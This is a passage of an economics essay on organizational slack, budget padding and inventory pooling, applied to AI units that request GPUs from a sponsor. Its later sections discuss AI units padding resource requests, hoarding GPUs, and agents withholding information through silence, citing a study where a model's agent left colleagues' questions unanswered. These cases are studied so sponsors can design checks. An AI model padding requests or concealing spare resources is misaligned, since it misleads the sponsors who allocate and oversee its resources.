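In the models of Niskanen and his critics, a surplus exists because someone wants it. Richard Cyert and James March described how a surplus could arise without anyone wanting it in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, a business sets targets and looks for savings mainly when it misses one. While it meets them, its costs can drift above the minimum.

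Cyert and March belonged to the Carnegie School, a group of economists and organization theorists that included Herbert Simon. According to Augier's *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* (2009), the group wanted to understand how people really make decisions, and thought standard economics neglected the institutional and mental limits on those decisions.

### A coalition that settles for enough

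Cyert and March treated a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, stockholders, suppliers, customers and others, each of whom must get enough from the firm to stay. Slack is the difference between the firm's total resources and the payments needed to keep the coalition together. Sigerstad (2004), in *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence*, lists their examples of slack, including excess wages, executive perquisites, and prices lower than needed to keep customers. A generous dividend also counts as slack, although it is not a cost of production.

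An aspiration level is the result that a person or firm regards as good enough. It adjusts slowly to experience. When a firm's income rises faster than its members' aspirations, the firm can obtain more than they demand, and some of the difference becomes slack.

Aspiration levels matter because people can't work out the best possible plan. According to *A Note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)* (Pitelis, 2007), firms in this theory try to meet targets, rely on rules of thumb, and attend to their goals one after another. A firm may concentrate on sales this month and costs the next without weighing the two together. When it misses a target, it looks for a remedy, a process Cyert and March called problemistic search. A firm that is meeting its cost target has no such prompt to look for savings.

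### A good year and a bad year

Suppose a software-testing company has revenue of $10 million and a minimum cost of $9 million. Its owners would close it if it made less than $1 million in profit, so it starts with no slack.

In the good year, customers pay $12 million for the same amount of testing. If costs stayed at $9 million, profit would be $3 million. But the owners base their profit target on what they are used to, so it rises only to $1.5 million. A team leader hires extra testers, a supplier raises its prices and nobody objects, and the company rents a floor but uses only half of it. Costs reach $10.5 million. Profit is on target, so nobody asks whether the company could do the same work for less.

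In the bad year, revenue falls to $10.8 million. At the previous year's costs, profit would be $300,000. The owners lower their profit target slightly, to $1.3 million, and the managers start looking for savings. They leave vacancies unfilled, give up the extra floor and bargain with suppliers, which saves $1 million. The company is back on target, so the managers stop looking, with $500,000 of avoidable cost still in place.

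| Millions of dollars | Start | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Actual cost | 9.0 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Profit, equal to the target | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Avoidable cost | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Total slack, including profit above $1 million | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Revenue fell by $1.2 million in the bad year, but profit fell by only $200,000 because the savings absorbed the rest. Cyert and March thought slack stabilized a firm in good times too. Here, the owners never saw a $3 million profit that might have raised their expectations much further. The people who lose in the bad year may not be the same people who gained in the good year.

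### How this differs from maximizing

A company that maximized profit would have spent $9 million every year. Managers who maximized slack and knew the owners would settle for $1 million would have paid them exactly that. They would have kept $2 million of avoidable cost in the good year and $800,000 in the bad one.

The two explanations call for different remedies. A slack maximizer hides its surplus, but a unit of the kind Cyert and March described may not know that it has one, so an auditor looking for concealment would find none. Raising the unit's target should be enough to make it search for savings, and it should give them up with little resistance, at least until people come to depend on the surplus.

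Firms can also acquire a surplus while working hard. Pitelis compares Cyert and March with the economist Edith Penrose, who argued in 1959 that firms always have some unused resources. Many resources come only in fixed sizes, and people need less time for a job as they learn it. Since the firm already pays for the spare resources, using them for something new costs almost nothing. Managers looking for profit therefore expand the business, and what people learn in the new activity frees more resources. Penrose's theory is more relevant to accumulation because in it a surplus pushes the firm to grow, while in Cyert and March's it mostly cushions the firm.

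### Whether slack is really unplanned

Cyert and March reported no significant evidence that firms planned their slack. Sigerstad doubts this, since coalition members bargain for slack payments and presumably know what they are doing. He also cites a 1971 study in which Wolf reports that Schiff and Lewin, and Oliver Williamson, believed managers bargain for slack on purpose, to protect themselves from uncertainty and to satisfy personal goals. If they are right, much of the slack that appears to build up unintentionally is deliberate, and some of it is padding.

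The evidence on timing also fits the theory poorly. Wolf found that slack tended to grow in prosperous times but did not rise and fall with profits. Sigerstad studied car manufacturers and their suppliers and found that the richness of a firm's environment was of little practical use in predicting its slack. The best predictor was the firm's own earlier pattern of gaining or shedding slack. Some firms may build up slack in lean times, for example by keeping extra staff because they fear they won't be able to hire later.

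So the account of how a surplus can begin in a good year is stronger than the account of how it ends in a bad one. This may be partly because, as Sigerstad points out, people can come to regard last year's excess payment as this year's minimum, and the firm can then no longer recover it as slack.

### Measuring slack with financial ratios

Many reforms of public management aim to reduce slack, so, as Busch (2002) argues in *Slack in public administration*, someone has to measure whether it has changed. Bourgeois observed in *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (1981) that writers usually discussed slack without trying to measure it, and he proposed measures based on companies' published accounts. With Singh, he later divided slack into three types. Marlin (2014), in *Industry Influences On Organizational Slack*, used these ratios for them:

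| Type | What it covers | Ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Resources the firm holds but has not committed | Current assets to current liabilities, with and without inventories; working capital to sales |
| Recoverable | Excess costs that the firm could cut if it had to | Selling, general and administrative expenses to sales; research and development to sales |
| Potential | Resources the firm could raise outside, mainly by borrowing | Debt to equity, to sales and to assets |

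Higher ratios indicate more available or recoverable slack. Potential slack is greater when its ratio is lower, because a company with little debt can borrow more easily. The testing company's $1.5 million of avoidable cost would be recoverable slack.

These ratios measure what a company has or spends, not what it needs. Marlin calculated them for 353 American manufacturers in 2010 and found significant differences among six industries on every ratio. Electronics companies spent an average of 11.4% of sales on research and development, while food companies spent 0.7%. It is more likely that electronics companies must keep developing new products to sell than that they had 16 times as much of this kind of slack. Comparing companies within one industry reduces this problem, though they can still need different amounts.

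How slack is measured can also change the result. In *An examination of the relationship between financial slack and organizational strategy*, a study of two industries, absolute measures of slack were consistently related to the strategies companies chose, but Bourgeois's relative measures were not.

*Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (2004) combined 66 studies and found that companies with more slack of any of the three types performed better financially. This fits Cyert and March's remark that "success tends to breed slack", but spare resources might also have helped the companies succeed. A profitable company is also likely to have more cash and less debt whether or not it has anything to spare.

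Moving a resource to another organization can make slack disappear from the first organization's accounts. Sigerstad found that inventories fell at the car manufacturers while they rose at the suppliers. The manufacturers could still control much of that stock through their contracts, so the supply chain may have had as much slack as before.

Wolf pointed out that measuring slack exactly would require knowing every alternative way of doing the work, but he cited indications that up to a quarter of operating expenses could be slack. Some slack becomes visible only after a firm cuts costs and finds that it can manage without what it cut.

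### What carries over to AI units

Applying this theory to AI units is mostly conjecture. The easiest part to identify is the aspiration level, which is usually a written condition, such as passing a set of tests, meeting a deadline or staying under a spending cap. Unlike a person's aspiration, a written target does not rise with experience. If the price of running a model halves and the cap stays the same, the unit can run the model twice as much and still meet its target. Niskanen's model better describes a unit told to get the highest possible score, because such a unit has no aspiration level.

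The comparison is weakest for the coalition, because an agent needs no payment to stay, although the people and suppliers around it do. Slack may also make an AI organization easier to run. A sponsor that gives two units their own GPUs doesn't have to decide whose job goes first, and where human attention is scarce, that alone could justify giving both units more than they need.

AI units could take attention to one goal at a time further than human firms do. A human firm that ignores costs one month can return to them the next, but subagents may never consider a cost limit that their orchestrator left out of their instructions, as happened with other constraints in the software team of Shen and colleagues.

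Whether agents look for savings unprompted depends on their training and instructions. An agent told only to make the tests pass has no obvious reason to check whether the servers reserved last month are still needed. Searching for fixes after failures could also push costs up. Suppose a unit adds a safeguard after each failure, such as another reviewing agent or more automatic retries, but doesn't remove any after a month without failures. After a year it may be running a dozen safeguards, some against faults that no longer occur.

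But searching for savings takes much less effort for an AI organization than for a human one. Human managers who leave costs alone while targets are met save their time for other problems. An AI organization could have one agent check every reservation each night, using some tokens, and slack of this kind might then never build up. The theory therefore applies best to organizations where nobody has assigned that job.

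A bad year might also never come. A company can lose income because its customers leave, but an AI unit comes under pressure only when its sponsor cuts its allocation or the supply runs short. If an organization's compute is growing quickly, neither may happen for a long time. A shortage could lead a unit to look for savings in some areas while hoarding in others. Sigerstad quotes Aldrich's suggestion that hoarding is probably more common in lean environments than in rich ones. A unit that doubts it could get its GPUs back has a reason to keep them.

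The three types of slack have rough counterparts among the things an AI unit holds:

- A warm server has a model already loaded and can answer at once. It is available slack if the unit can hand it to someone else without delay.
- Standing agents, which stay running between tasks, resemble surplus staff and so count as recoverable slack. The saving from stopping them may be small unless they hold memory or a GPU.
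- Cached data are saved copies or results of earlier work. Deleting them recovers storage, but the unit may later have to pay to produce them again.
- Idle context is old text, such as logs from a finished step, that a model still reads each time it runs. If an agent carries 50,000 tokens of it through 200 calls, the model processes 10 million unnecessary tokens. This is an excess cost, which makes it recoverable slack, but removing it saves money without freeing anything the unit could lend.
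- Permission to rent more GPUs from an outside supplier is potential slack, like a company's ability to borrow.

Records of use are more direct than financial ratios, but they have the same weakness. Two units with the same average use can need very different reserves. Suppose each holds 140 GPUs and uses 100 on average, or 71%. The first is the unit from the earlier example, whose weekly need has a standard deviation of 20, so it needs more than 140 in roughly one week a year. The second unit's weekly need has a standard deviation of 2, so it needs more than 104 about as rarely. The second could give up 36 GPUs with little effect, but the first would often run short if it gave up that many.

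A sponsor could tell them apart by looking at the variation as well as the average, if the records covered enough weeks. A short trial could mislead the sponsor. If it cut the first unit to 120 GPUs, the unit would run short in about eight weeks of the year. But if each week's need is independent of the last, the unit would still have an even chance of getting through a four-week trial without a shortage.

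## Padded estimates in budget requests

A sponsor that cannot work out a unit's needs from records of past use can ask the unit. In participative budgeting, the people who must meet a budget help set it. They often know more than their superiors about what the work will cost and how much they can produce. They also know that their superiors will judge them against the agreed figure, so a sales team that expects to sell 100 machines has a reason to forecast 80, and a department that expects to spend $100,000 has a reason to ask for $120,000.

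This kind of padding requires a unit to have private information, as in Niskanen's model, and a stake in the figure. Participation in setting the budget could therefore increase or reduce padding. *A SEM-NCA approach towards the impact of participative budgeting on budgetary slack* (2023) cites a 1985 study by Mark Young as evidence that participation increases slack, and several later studies as evidence that it reduces slack because subordinates who take part share more of what they know.

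Schiff and Lewin (1970) and Onsi (1973) treated budgetary slack as a problem because it raises a firm's costs and lowers its profits. Stevens (2002), in *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, contrasts this view with Kenneth Merchant's field research, which suggests that superiors sometimes allow slack on purpose to encourage coordination, motivation and innovation.

### Experiments on padding and honesty

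Padding is hard to measure in field studies because nobody outside the unit knows the true figure. In a laboratory, the experimenter can find out that figure or set it.

Stevens had 52 accounting students translate numbers into letters on a computer for five rounds. Each round paid $1.35, plus five cents for every unit of work above the budget the student had proposed. A student able to produce 20 units would earn $1.35 with an honest budget of 20 and $2.35 with a budget of zero, so a purely self-interested student would always propose zero.

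The students padded their budgets, but they stopped well short of the maximum even after five rounds. Waller had seen the same restraint in 1988, when his subjects set their budgets at an average of 80% of what they expected to produce, although a budget of zero would have paid them most. Stevens suspected that social pressure explained part of this, since other subjects or the experimenters had counted each person's output in the earlier experiments. He varied what the manager, played by an experimenter, could see. Some students had to report both their past output and their new budget, some only the budget, and some nothing. Students said they worried less about their reputation when the manager could see less, but their ethical concerns did not weaken. Students who reported more of either concern tended to build in less slack.

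Evans, Hannan and colleagues (2001), in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, also found that people often gave up money to report honestly. Some of this honesty may be for show. In *Honest Lies*, participants predicted die rolls and then reported the results themselves, so they could have earned more by biasing their predictions and cheating to match. They hardly biased their predictions, though they did cheat when reporting the rolls. Ninety-five percent gave up some earnings to look honest, but only 44% showed an intrinsic preference for honesty.

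None of these subjects faced a superior who could reject their budget, as most sponsors can. *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals* (Douthit and Stevens, 2015) gave the superior that power. A project would bring in 200 experimental dollars and cost anything from 0 to 200, and only the subordinate learned the cost. If the superior accepted the proposed budget, the subordinate kept the difference between the budget and the true cost. If the superior rejected it, neither of them earned anything from the project.

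In one version the subordinate had to state what the project cost. In another the subordinate offered the superior an amount of profit without stating any cost. The money at stake was the same, but only a subordinate who had to name a cost would have to lie to get more of it. The experiment also varied whether subordinates knew how much the superior had been given at the start. Each of the four combinations had 15 subordinates and 15 superiors, who changed partners after each of 20 rounds. The subordinates claimed these shares of the slack available to them:

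| | Superior's pay known | Superior's pay private |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate offers an amount of profit | 56% | 61% |
| Subordinate states a cost | 49% | 41% |

When the superior's pay was private, having to state a cost reduced slack by 20 percentage points and raised the superior's average profit from about 30 experimental dollars to 49. When the pay was known, slack fell by seven points, a statistically marginal result. Douthit and Stevens argue that people who can see each other's pay think more about fair shares and less about honesty. They expect the private version to be closer to a real workplace, where subordinates seldom know what a project is worth to their boss. Rankin, Schwartz and Young had found in 2008 that stating a cost made no difference when the superior could refuse, so the wording of a request may matter a lot in some settings and not at all in others.

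Superiors rejected between 22% and 34% of the budgets, although they never earned anything by doing so. In a second experiment, superiors who paid a higher salary received budgets with less padding, but the savings did not cover the extra pay.

These subjects were padding for themselves, but a department head usually pads for a whole department, which seems easier to justify. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that managers reported less honestly when other employees shared the benefit of the slack.

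### A pay scheme that rewards accurate forecasts

A sponsor can also try to make honesty pay. Soviet planners faced enterprises that understated their capacity in order to get easy targets, and from 1971 they introduced a bonus that depended on the enterprise's own forecast as well as its output. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), worked out why this should produce honest forecasts. Leaving out a constant, the bonus is

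βF + α(y − F) if output y reaches the forecast F

βF − γ(F − y) if output falls short

Each unit forecast earns β, each unit above the forecast earns α, and each unit of shortfall loses γ. The scheme works if α < β < γ.

Let β = 2, α = 1 and γ = 3, and suppose that an enterprise knows it will produce 100 units. A forecast of 100 pays 200. A forecast of 80 pays 160 plus 20 for the surplus, for a total of 180, because each of the 20 surplus units earns 1 instead of 2. A forecast of 120 pays 240 minus a penalty of 60, which is also 180, because each of the 20 missing units adds 2 to the forecast payment but incurs a penalty of 3.

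An enterprise that is unsure of its output should choose the forecast for which

probability of reaching the forecast = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

With these coefficients the probability is one half, so the enterprise forecasts its median output. If the planners raise γ to 5, the probability rises to three quarters, and the enterprise forecasts a lower figure. Weitzman thought planners should set the coefficients in proportion to what each unit is worth. A unit delivered as promised is worth more than an unexpected extra one, because others can plan around it. The harm from a missing unit can be far greater than the value of either, especially in raw materials, where one shortage causes others.

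Weitzman noted that the scheme also works for costs, with the signs reversed, so a sponsor could apply it to requests for computing power. An AI unit would lose two points for each GPU it requested, get one back for each it turned out not to need, and lose three for each it needed beyond the request. A unit from the earlier example, with an average need of 100 GPUs and a standard deviation of 20, would request 100. If the penalty for each GPU beyond the request were five points instead of three, the unit would request about 113, adding a safety margin of 13 GPUs. The sponsor can therefore control the size of the margin by setting the penalty.

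The proof assumes that the forecast affects only this year's bonus. Weitzman took the enterprise's inputs as fixed, whereas an AI unit's request determines how many GPUs it gets. If the unit knows that it needs 100, it loses one point for each GPU it requests beyond that, so it will over-request whenever it values a spare GPU at more than one point. The sponsor could raise the penalty, but it would have to know how much the unit values a spare GPU, and the scheme was supposed to work without that kind of information.

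An enterprise may also forecast low to get an easier target in the future. The Soviet planners began by announcing a tentative target, and an enterprise's planned bonus depended on how far its own forecast was above or below it. If planners use this year's forecast as next year's tentative target and keep the tentative bonus the same, then with β = 2, an enterprise that forecasts 80 when it could produce 100 loses 20 in bonus this year but gains 40 next year. This is the ratchet, in which past results become the starting point for the next allocation. Weitzman left it out of his analysis as "very messy", though he thought the Soviet scheme reduced the problem because planners were supposed to fix the targets and coefficients for five years. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977) began to analyze the two-year case.

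Experiments support the scheme only under some conditions. Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) found that a truth-inducing scheme produced less slack than one that rewarded slack when subordinates had private information about their own ability, but made no significant difference when the superior had the same information. Waller found that switching to such a scheme reduced slack significantly only among risk-neutral people. This fits Weitzman's theory, in which anyone who dislikes risk makes a more cautious forecast. Young's experiment had also identified risk aversion as an important cause of slack. Some of what these studies count as budgetary slack is therefore probably a safety margin rather than an attempt to mislead.

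According to Stevens, a 1991 experiment by Chow and others found that a simpler rule, a budget floor based on past performance, reduced slack as effectively as truth-inducing pay. But such a floor is itself a ratchet, which gives people a reason to hold back so that the floor stays low. The budgeting experiments before Stevens's lasted no more than three periods, which left participants little time to learn this.

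Paying for honesty can also weaken people's existing honesty. *Think Twice before Going for Incentives* reports that a superior's choice of a truth-telling contract had the intended effect on incentives but also a side effect that made cost reports less honest. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It*, more intense incentive pay made subjects' reports less truthful, while honest peers made them more truthful. The audit team's effectiveness made no significant difference.

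### Why a sponsor may tolerate some slack

A sponsor with no special pay scheme can still limit padding by capping what it will pay. Antle and Eppen (1985), in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, showed that the best cap usually leaves some units with more than they need and excludes some worthwhile projects.

In a simple example, a project is worth 105 to the sponsor and is equally likely to cost 60, 80 or 100. Only the unit knows the actual cost. The sponsor announces a fixed payment, and the unit does the project if the payment covers the cost.

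| Fixed payment | Chance the project goes ahead | Sponsor's expected gain | Expected slack | Expected loss from rejected projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1/3 | 15.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 80 | 2/3 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 25, the sponsor's average gain if it knew the cost. The best payment for the sponsor is 80. When the project costs 60, the unit keeps 20 it didn't need, and when it costs 100, the sponsor loses a project that would have gained it 5. Paying 60 would eliminate slack but lose too many good projects, and paying 100 would fund every project but give most of the gain to the unit.

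The cap has the same effect as requiring a high rate of return. The sponsor accepts a project that returns 105 on a payment of 80, a gain of 31%, but refuses one that would earn 5%, even if its capital costs it nothing. This matches the observation that companies often require a higher return from internal projects than they pay for capital. The sponsor may have done the best it could with what it knew, even if an auditor finds both idle resources and rejected good projects in the organization and might suspect bad management.

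This works only if the sponsor keeps to its cap. Once a unit claims a cost of 100, the sponsor would gain 5 by giving in. If units expect it to give in, they will all claim 100, and the sponsor's expected gain will fall from 16.7 to 5. Software that enforces a fixed cap might hold out better than a manager who hears a good case for an exception, but an orchestrating agent that reads each unit's written case might do no better than the manager.

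The experiments on honesty also matter for where to set the cap. Suppose some units report their true cost and accept exactly that, while the rest claim as much as they can get. A sponsor does better with a cap of 100 than with a cap of 80 only if more than seven in eight units are honest. Below that proportion, the sponsor should keep rejecting the expensive project, even though most units that propose it may be telling the truth.

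*Project Evaluation and Control in Decentralized Firms* shows that rationing need not be the only rational response when a result depends on the unit's effort as well as on the money invested. A planner can also use extra resources to discourage exaggeration. In the model of *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026), the planner gives some units more than they ask for, so a unit with a small need that inflated its request would be left with a surplus that is costly to hold. When this holding cost was small, designing for truthful reports improved results by 12% on average, or by 7.9% when demand was three times as variable. The method doesn't work if holding a surplus costs nothing, as when a unit can leave a GPU idle for free.

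### When the estimate comes from a language model

An AI unit may have less private information than a human department, because its logs can show what each past job consumed and sometimes the reasoning that led to an estimate. In the experiment by Chow, Cooper and Waller, the pay scheme made no significant difference to slack once the superior knew what the subordinate could do. A sponsor with good logs might therefore not need special incentives.

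Logs and other records of use don't show the least that a job could have used. A sponsor may also be unable to read an agent's reasoning. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acted for employees in a staffing exercise that set honesty against confidentiality and getting the task done. The researchers checked the reasoning of seven models whose parameters are public, but not of Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whose full reasoning is not available. Agents can also withhold information by staying silent. In two runs with a DeepSeek model, one employee's agent sent its colleagues no messages, and in one of these it told the employee that it had left two colleagues' questions unanswered. If a unit stayed silent about its spare GPUs in this way, a sponsor would have no false statement to find.

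A sponsor can also ask a model for the same estimate many times, which wouldn't be useful with a manager who remembers the last answer. Averaging the answers reduces random error but doesn't remove padding. Suppose a model expects to need 100 GPUs but adds 40 to each request, and its answers also vary at random with a standard deviation of 20. The average of 25 independent answers would have a standard error of only 4, but it would still be close to 140.

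To find padding, the sponsor has to vary whether the estimate affects the unit's allocation. It could ask one copy of the model how many GPUs a job will need, for a report that affects nobody's allocation, and ask another copy how many it requests for the same job. A gap between the two answers might be padding or an honest safety margin, so the sponsor could also ask for a figure that the unit expects to exceed in one job out of ten. For one of the 25 units in the earlier example, that figure is about 126. If the unit says 140, only about 2% of its jobs will exceed it. The high answer could still come from poor forecasting, since agents also make honest errors about how much they will need.

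No published experiment appears to have tested language models directly for budget padding. The closest work is on advice. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a model sees a fact hidden from the recipient and a payoff rule that may reward it for misleading the recipient, then sends a short message. The benchmark covers eight models and compares instructions that stress honesty with instructions that stress the payoff. A budget version would replace the hidden fact with a cost. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test by Phelps and Ranson (2023), in which agents in an online shopping task served people with competing goals. The models' choices depended on which information each party had, and a model's earlier training could override what its immediate user wanted.

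An evaluator could test for padding directly with the game that Douthit and Stevens used, by putting a language model in the subordinate's place, telling it the project's cost, and measuring what share of the available slack it claims. Human subordinates claimed between 41% and 61%. If the model claimed no slack when it had to state a cost, but half the slack when it only had to offer an amount of profit, it would be avoiding false statements but still padding. A sponsor could then reduce padding by requiring every request to state an expected cost. The evaluator should also tell some copies of the model that the surplus goes to other agents in the unit, because people were less honest when colleagues benefited.

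Such a test would start with a model that knows its cost. In practice an agent may have to run trials to learn its cost, and the sponsor gets much of the benefit. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* studies a related problem, in which one agent uses its own resources to gather information that mainly helps the next agent in line. A unit that skipped the trials might ask for 140 GPUs without having any estimate to exaggerate. Rewarding accurate forecasts would give it a reason to run them, if the reward shapes its training or otherwise affects its behavior. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines payments with audits for agents whose own reports determine which of them get scarce slots.

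## Safety margins in each unit versus one shared reserve

Even if every unit reports its needs honestly, an organization can end up with a large surplus. Each of the 25 units in the earlier example needs 100 GPUs on average, with a standard deviation of 20 from week to week. If those needs are normally distributed and each unit wants enough GPUs for 95% of weeks, each must hold 1.645 standard deviations more than its average, or about 33 spare GPUs. The 25 margins add up to about 822 GPUs, a third of the 2,500 that the organization needs in an average week.

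If the units' needs vary independently, one pooled reserve of about 165 GPUs would cover the organization's total need in 95% of weeks, so units would run short in only 5%. With separate margins, at least one unit runs short in about 72% of weeks, usually while others have spare GPUs.

### The square-root rule

This result comes from research on inventories. Eppen (1979), in *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, compared locations that each keep their own stock with a central store that serves them all. The newsboy of the title must decide how many papers to buy before he knows how many he can sell. If each unsold paper costs him h and each missed sale costs him p, his best stock q satisfies

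probability that demand is no more than q = p / (p + h)

An AI unit is therefore right to aim for enough GPUs to meet its demand 95% of the time if being one GPU short costs 19 times as much as having one idle.

When demand is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best stock is μ + zσ, where z is 1.645 for 95% cover. N separate locations hold a total margin of Nzσ. If their demands are independent, the variances add up, so total demand has a variance of Nσ² and a standard deviation of σ√N. A central store needs a margin of only

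zσ√N

Pooling therefore divides the margin by √N, which is 5 for the 25 units. The expected cost of surpluses and shortages falls by the same factor, because it is also proportional to the standard deviation.

The rule applies only to the margin. The organization still needs 2,500 GPUs in an average week, so pooling cuts its total from about 3,322 to 2,665, or by 20%. Aydın, Guler and Kayış (2012), in *A Copula Approach to Inventory Pooling Problems with Newsvendor Products*, point out that when demand is normally distributed, pooling lowers total stock only if the target cover is above 50%. If GPUs were so expensive that each unit aimed for 40% cover, each would hold about 95, and pooling would raise the total from 2,373 to 2,475 but still reduce the combined cost of idle and missing GPUs.

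### When units are busy at the same time

The square-root rule works because one unit's busy week often coincides with another's quiet one. If each pair of units has a correlation of r, the variance of their total need is

Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²

The second term adds the covariance rσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of units. With 25 units and r = 0.5, the variance rises from 10,000 to 130,000 and the standard deviation from 100 to about 361.

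| Correlation between units | Pooled reserve for 95% cover | Saving compared with separate margins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 303 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 593 | 28% |
| 1 | 822 | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between units nearly doubles the shared reserve they need. When the correlation r is positive, the saving can't exceed 1 − √r, however many units share the reserve. At r = 0.5 that limit is 29%, and the saving with 25 units is already close to it.

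Units that run the same model could easily have correlated needs. A new version of the model might lead all of them to repeat their tests in the same week, and after an outage they might all retry their failed jobs at once. An organization could estimate r from its own usage records, but only if they include some of these surges.

Separate customers' demands can offset each other much better. In *C2CServe*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined three weeks of requests to 89 language models at Alibaba. The median active model was idle in 96% of the hours observed, and one model's peak often came while another was idle, so total demand was smoother than demand for any single model.

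Alibaba has also used pooling to save GPUs. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that served 47 models in Alibaba's model marketplace with 213 GPUs, where the company had previously used 1,192. This cut the whole stock by 82%, far more than the 20% in the example. One reason is that a model with its own GPU occupies it however few requests arrive. Another is that Aegaeon can interrupt one model's work to run another, while earlier sharing methods typically managed no more than two or three models per GPU. The saving therefore reflects a better scheduler as well as pooling.

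Rare but very large demands also weaken the case for a shared reserve. Bimpikis and Markakis, in *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*, show that for one family of distributions, pooling divides the margin by

N^((α − 1)/α)

where a lower α makes extreme demands more likely. Normal demand has α = 2, which gives the square-root rule. With α = 1.5, pooling 25 units would divide the margin by 2.9 instead of 5. An AI organization might be in this position if one unit occasionally launches a training run that needs hundreds of GPUs, since quiet weeks elsewhere would free too few to supply it.

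### Margins added at every level

Margins can also compound as a request passes up a hierarchy, because each level adds its own margin to a figure that already includes the margins from below. Suppose a subagent expects a job to need 100 GPU-hours and asks for 120 to be safe. If the three levels above it each add 20%, the request grows to 144, then 173, then 207 GPU-hours, more than twice the original estimate.

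A fixed percentage is also the wrong kind of margin, because the needs of larger groups vary proportionally less. If units' needs are independent, the margin required to cover them with 95% probability is 33% for one unit, 15% for a group of five and under 7% for all 25. A level that manages more units should therefore use a smaller percentage and apply it to their average needs.

To avoid stacking margins, each level could report its expected need and its uncertainty as separate figures, and the sponsor could add one margin at the top. If a higher level knows of another risk, for example that the client may extend the project, it should add an allowance for that risk alone.

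### Critical-chain project management

Project managers face a similar problem with time. In the business novel *Critical Chain* (1997), Eliyahu Goldratt proposed removing the safety margin from each task and giving the whole project one shared buffer. The critical chain is the longest sequence of tasks that must follow one another, because one task needs another's result or because both need the same person or machine. The planner gives each task a duration it has about an even chance of meeting and puts the project buffer at the end of the chain. Smaller buffers protect the points where other sequences join the chain. Managers track how fast the project uses up its buffer instead of treating every late task as a failure.

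Goldratt argued that people waste the safety margins in individual tasks. Someone with a comfortable deadline may start late or switch between several jobs. Someone who finishes early may not say so, because the next estimate might be tighter. Even if they do, the next person may not be ready to begin. The project then loses time on late tasks without gaining any from early ones.

A common rule sets the shared buffer at half of the time removed from the tasks. Suppose a chain has four tasks, each with a cautious estimate of 10 days and an even chance of finishing within 5. The cautious plan takes 40 days, while the plan with a shared buffer takes 20 days plus a buffer of 10. If delays are independent, the square-root rule also gives a buffer of 10 days. With 25 such tasks, however, the half rule gives 62.5 days and the square-root rule only 25. The half rule would then bring back much of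 the surplus it was meant to remove.

The buffer may also need to be larger than the square-root rule suggests. A 5-day task can run 10 days late but cannot finish 10 days early, so adding up durations that each task has an even chance of meeting will usually underestimate the average total. A single cause, such as a late design change, can also delay several tasks.

The statistical argument for sharing a buffer is stronger than the evidence for Goldratt's claims about behavior. Much of the support for the method comes from companies that adopted it and consultants who teach it, often with no comparison to similar projects that kept the old method. Adopters also tend to run fewer projects at once, which can speed up the work by itself. A faster project doesn't prove that its task margins were being wasted.

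These behavioral claims may matter less for AI units, because an agent normally starts when it receives a task, and software can start the next task as soon as the previous one ends. The statistical argument still applies if the tasks' delays are mostly independent.

### The rationing game

A shared reserve also needs a rule for weeks when requests exceed it. One rule that seems fair is to give every unit the same fraction of its request. In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) showed that this rule gives buyers a reason to inflate their orders, which they called the rationing game.

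Suppose 25 units each need 100 GPUs, but only 2,000 are available and they are divided in proportion to requests. If every unit asks for 100, each gets 80. If one unit asks for 130 instead, it gets about 103 and the others get about 79. The others have the same incentive to exaggerate, and if all of them ask for 130, each gets 80 again. The exaggeration gains them nothing, but the sponsor now sees requests for 3,250 GPUs when the true need is 2,500. Every unit has padded its request, although each wants only enough for its work.

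In the model, identical retailers place their orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. If there is enough, each retailer gets its full order and bears the cost of any stock it can't sell. If there isn't, the manufacturer divides its output in proportion to the orders. When each retailer responds as well as it can to the others' orders, all of them order more than they would if supply were unlimited, but the risk of unsold stock limits how much more. A unit that can leave GPUs idle for free has no such limit, and if everyone knew that supply would fall short, each unit would have a reason to keep raising its request.

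The inflation can grow from one level to the next, since retailers exaggerate their orders to wholesalers, and wholesalers who fear a shortage exaggerate theirs to the manufacturer. In an AI organization, an orchestrator could add its own exaggeration to requests that its subagents had already inflated. Lee and colleagues warn that the manufacturer can learn little from such orders and may even be misled. They also note that an imaginary shortage can prompt buyers to exaggerate. Their theorem shows that buyers have an incentive to exaggerate, but not how much real buyers do so.

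One of their remedies is to divide scarce supply according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers. An organization could similarly divide resources among AI units according to past use, although a unit could then raise its next share by running needless jobs. The manufacturer can also tell buyers how much stock it has, which helps if they wrongly believe there is a shortage, but not if the shortage is real.

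A third remedy is a contract that gradually limits how much a buyer can change its order. In one common form, the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later it can change the forecast by up to 30%, and four weeks after that by up to 15%, at which point the order becomes binding. Free returns encourage gaming because they make it safe to order too much. This is a problem for a sponsor that wants units to return idle GPUs, because making returns easy also makes it less risky to request too many.

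### When units should keep their own margins

The calculation for the pooled reserve assumes that a spare GPU can move to any unit at no cost. Fafe and Goyal (2026), in *Multi-location Newsvendor*, studied locations that keep their own stock but can ship it to each other once they know their demand. If each transfer costs ℓ, each surplus item h and each missing item b, the best stocks satisfy

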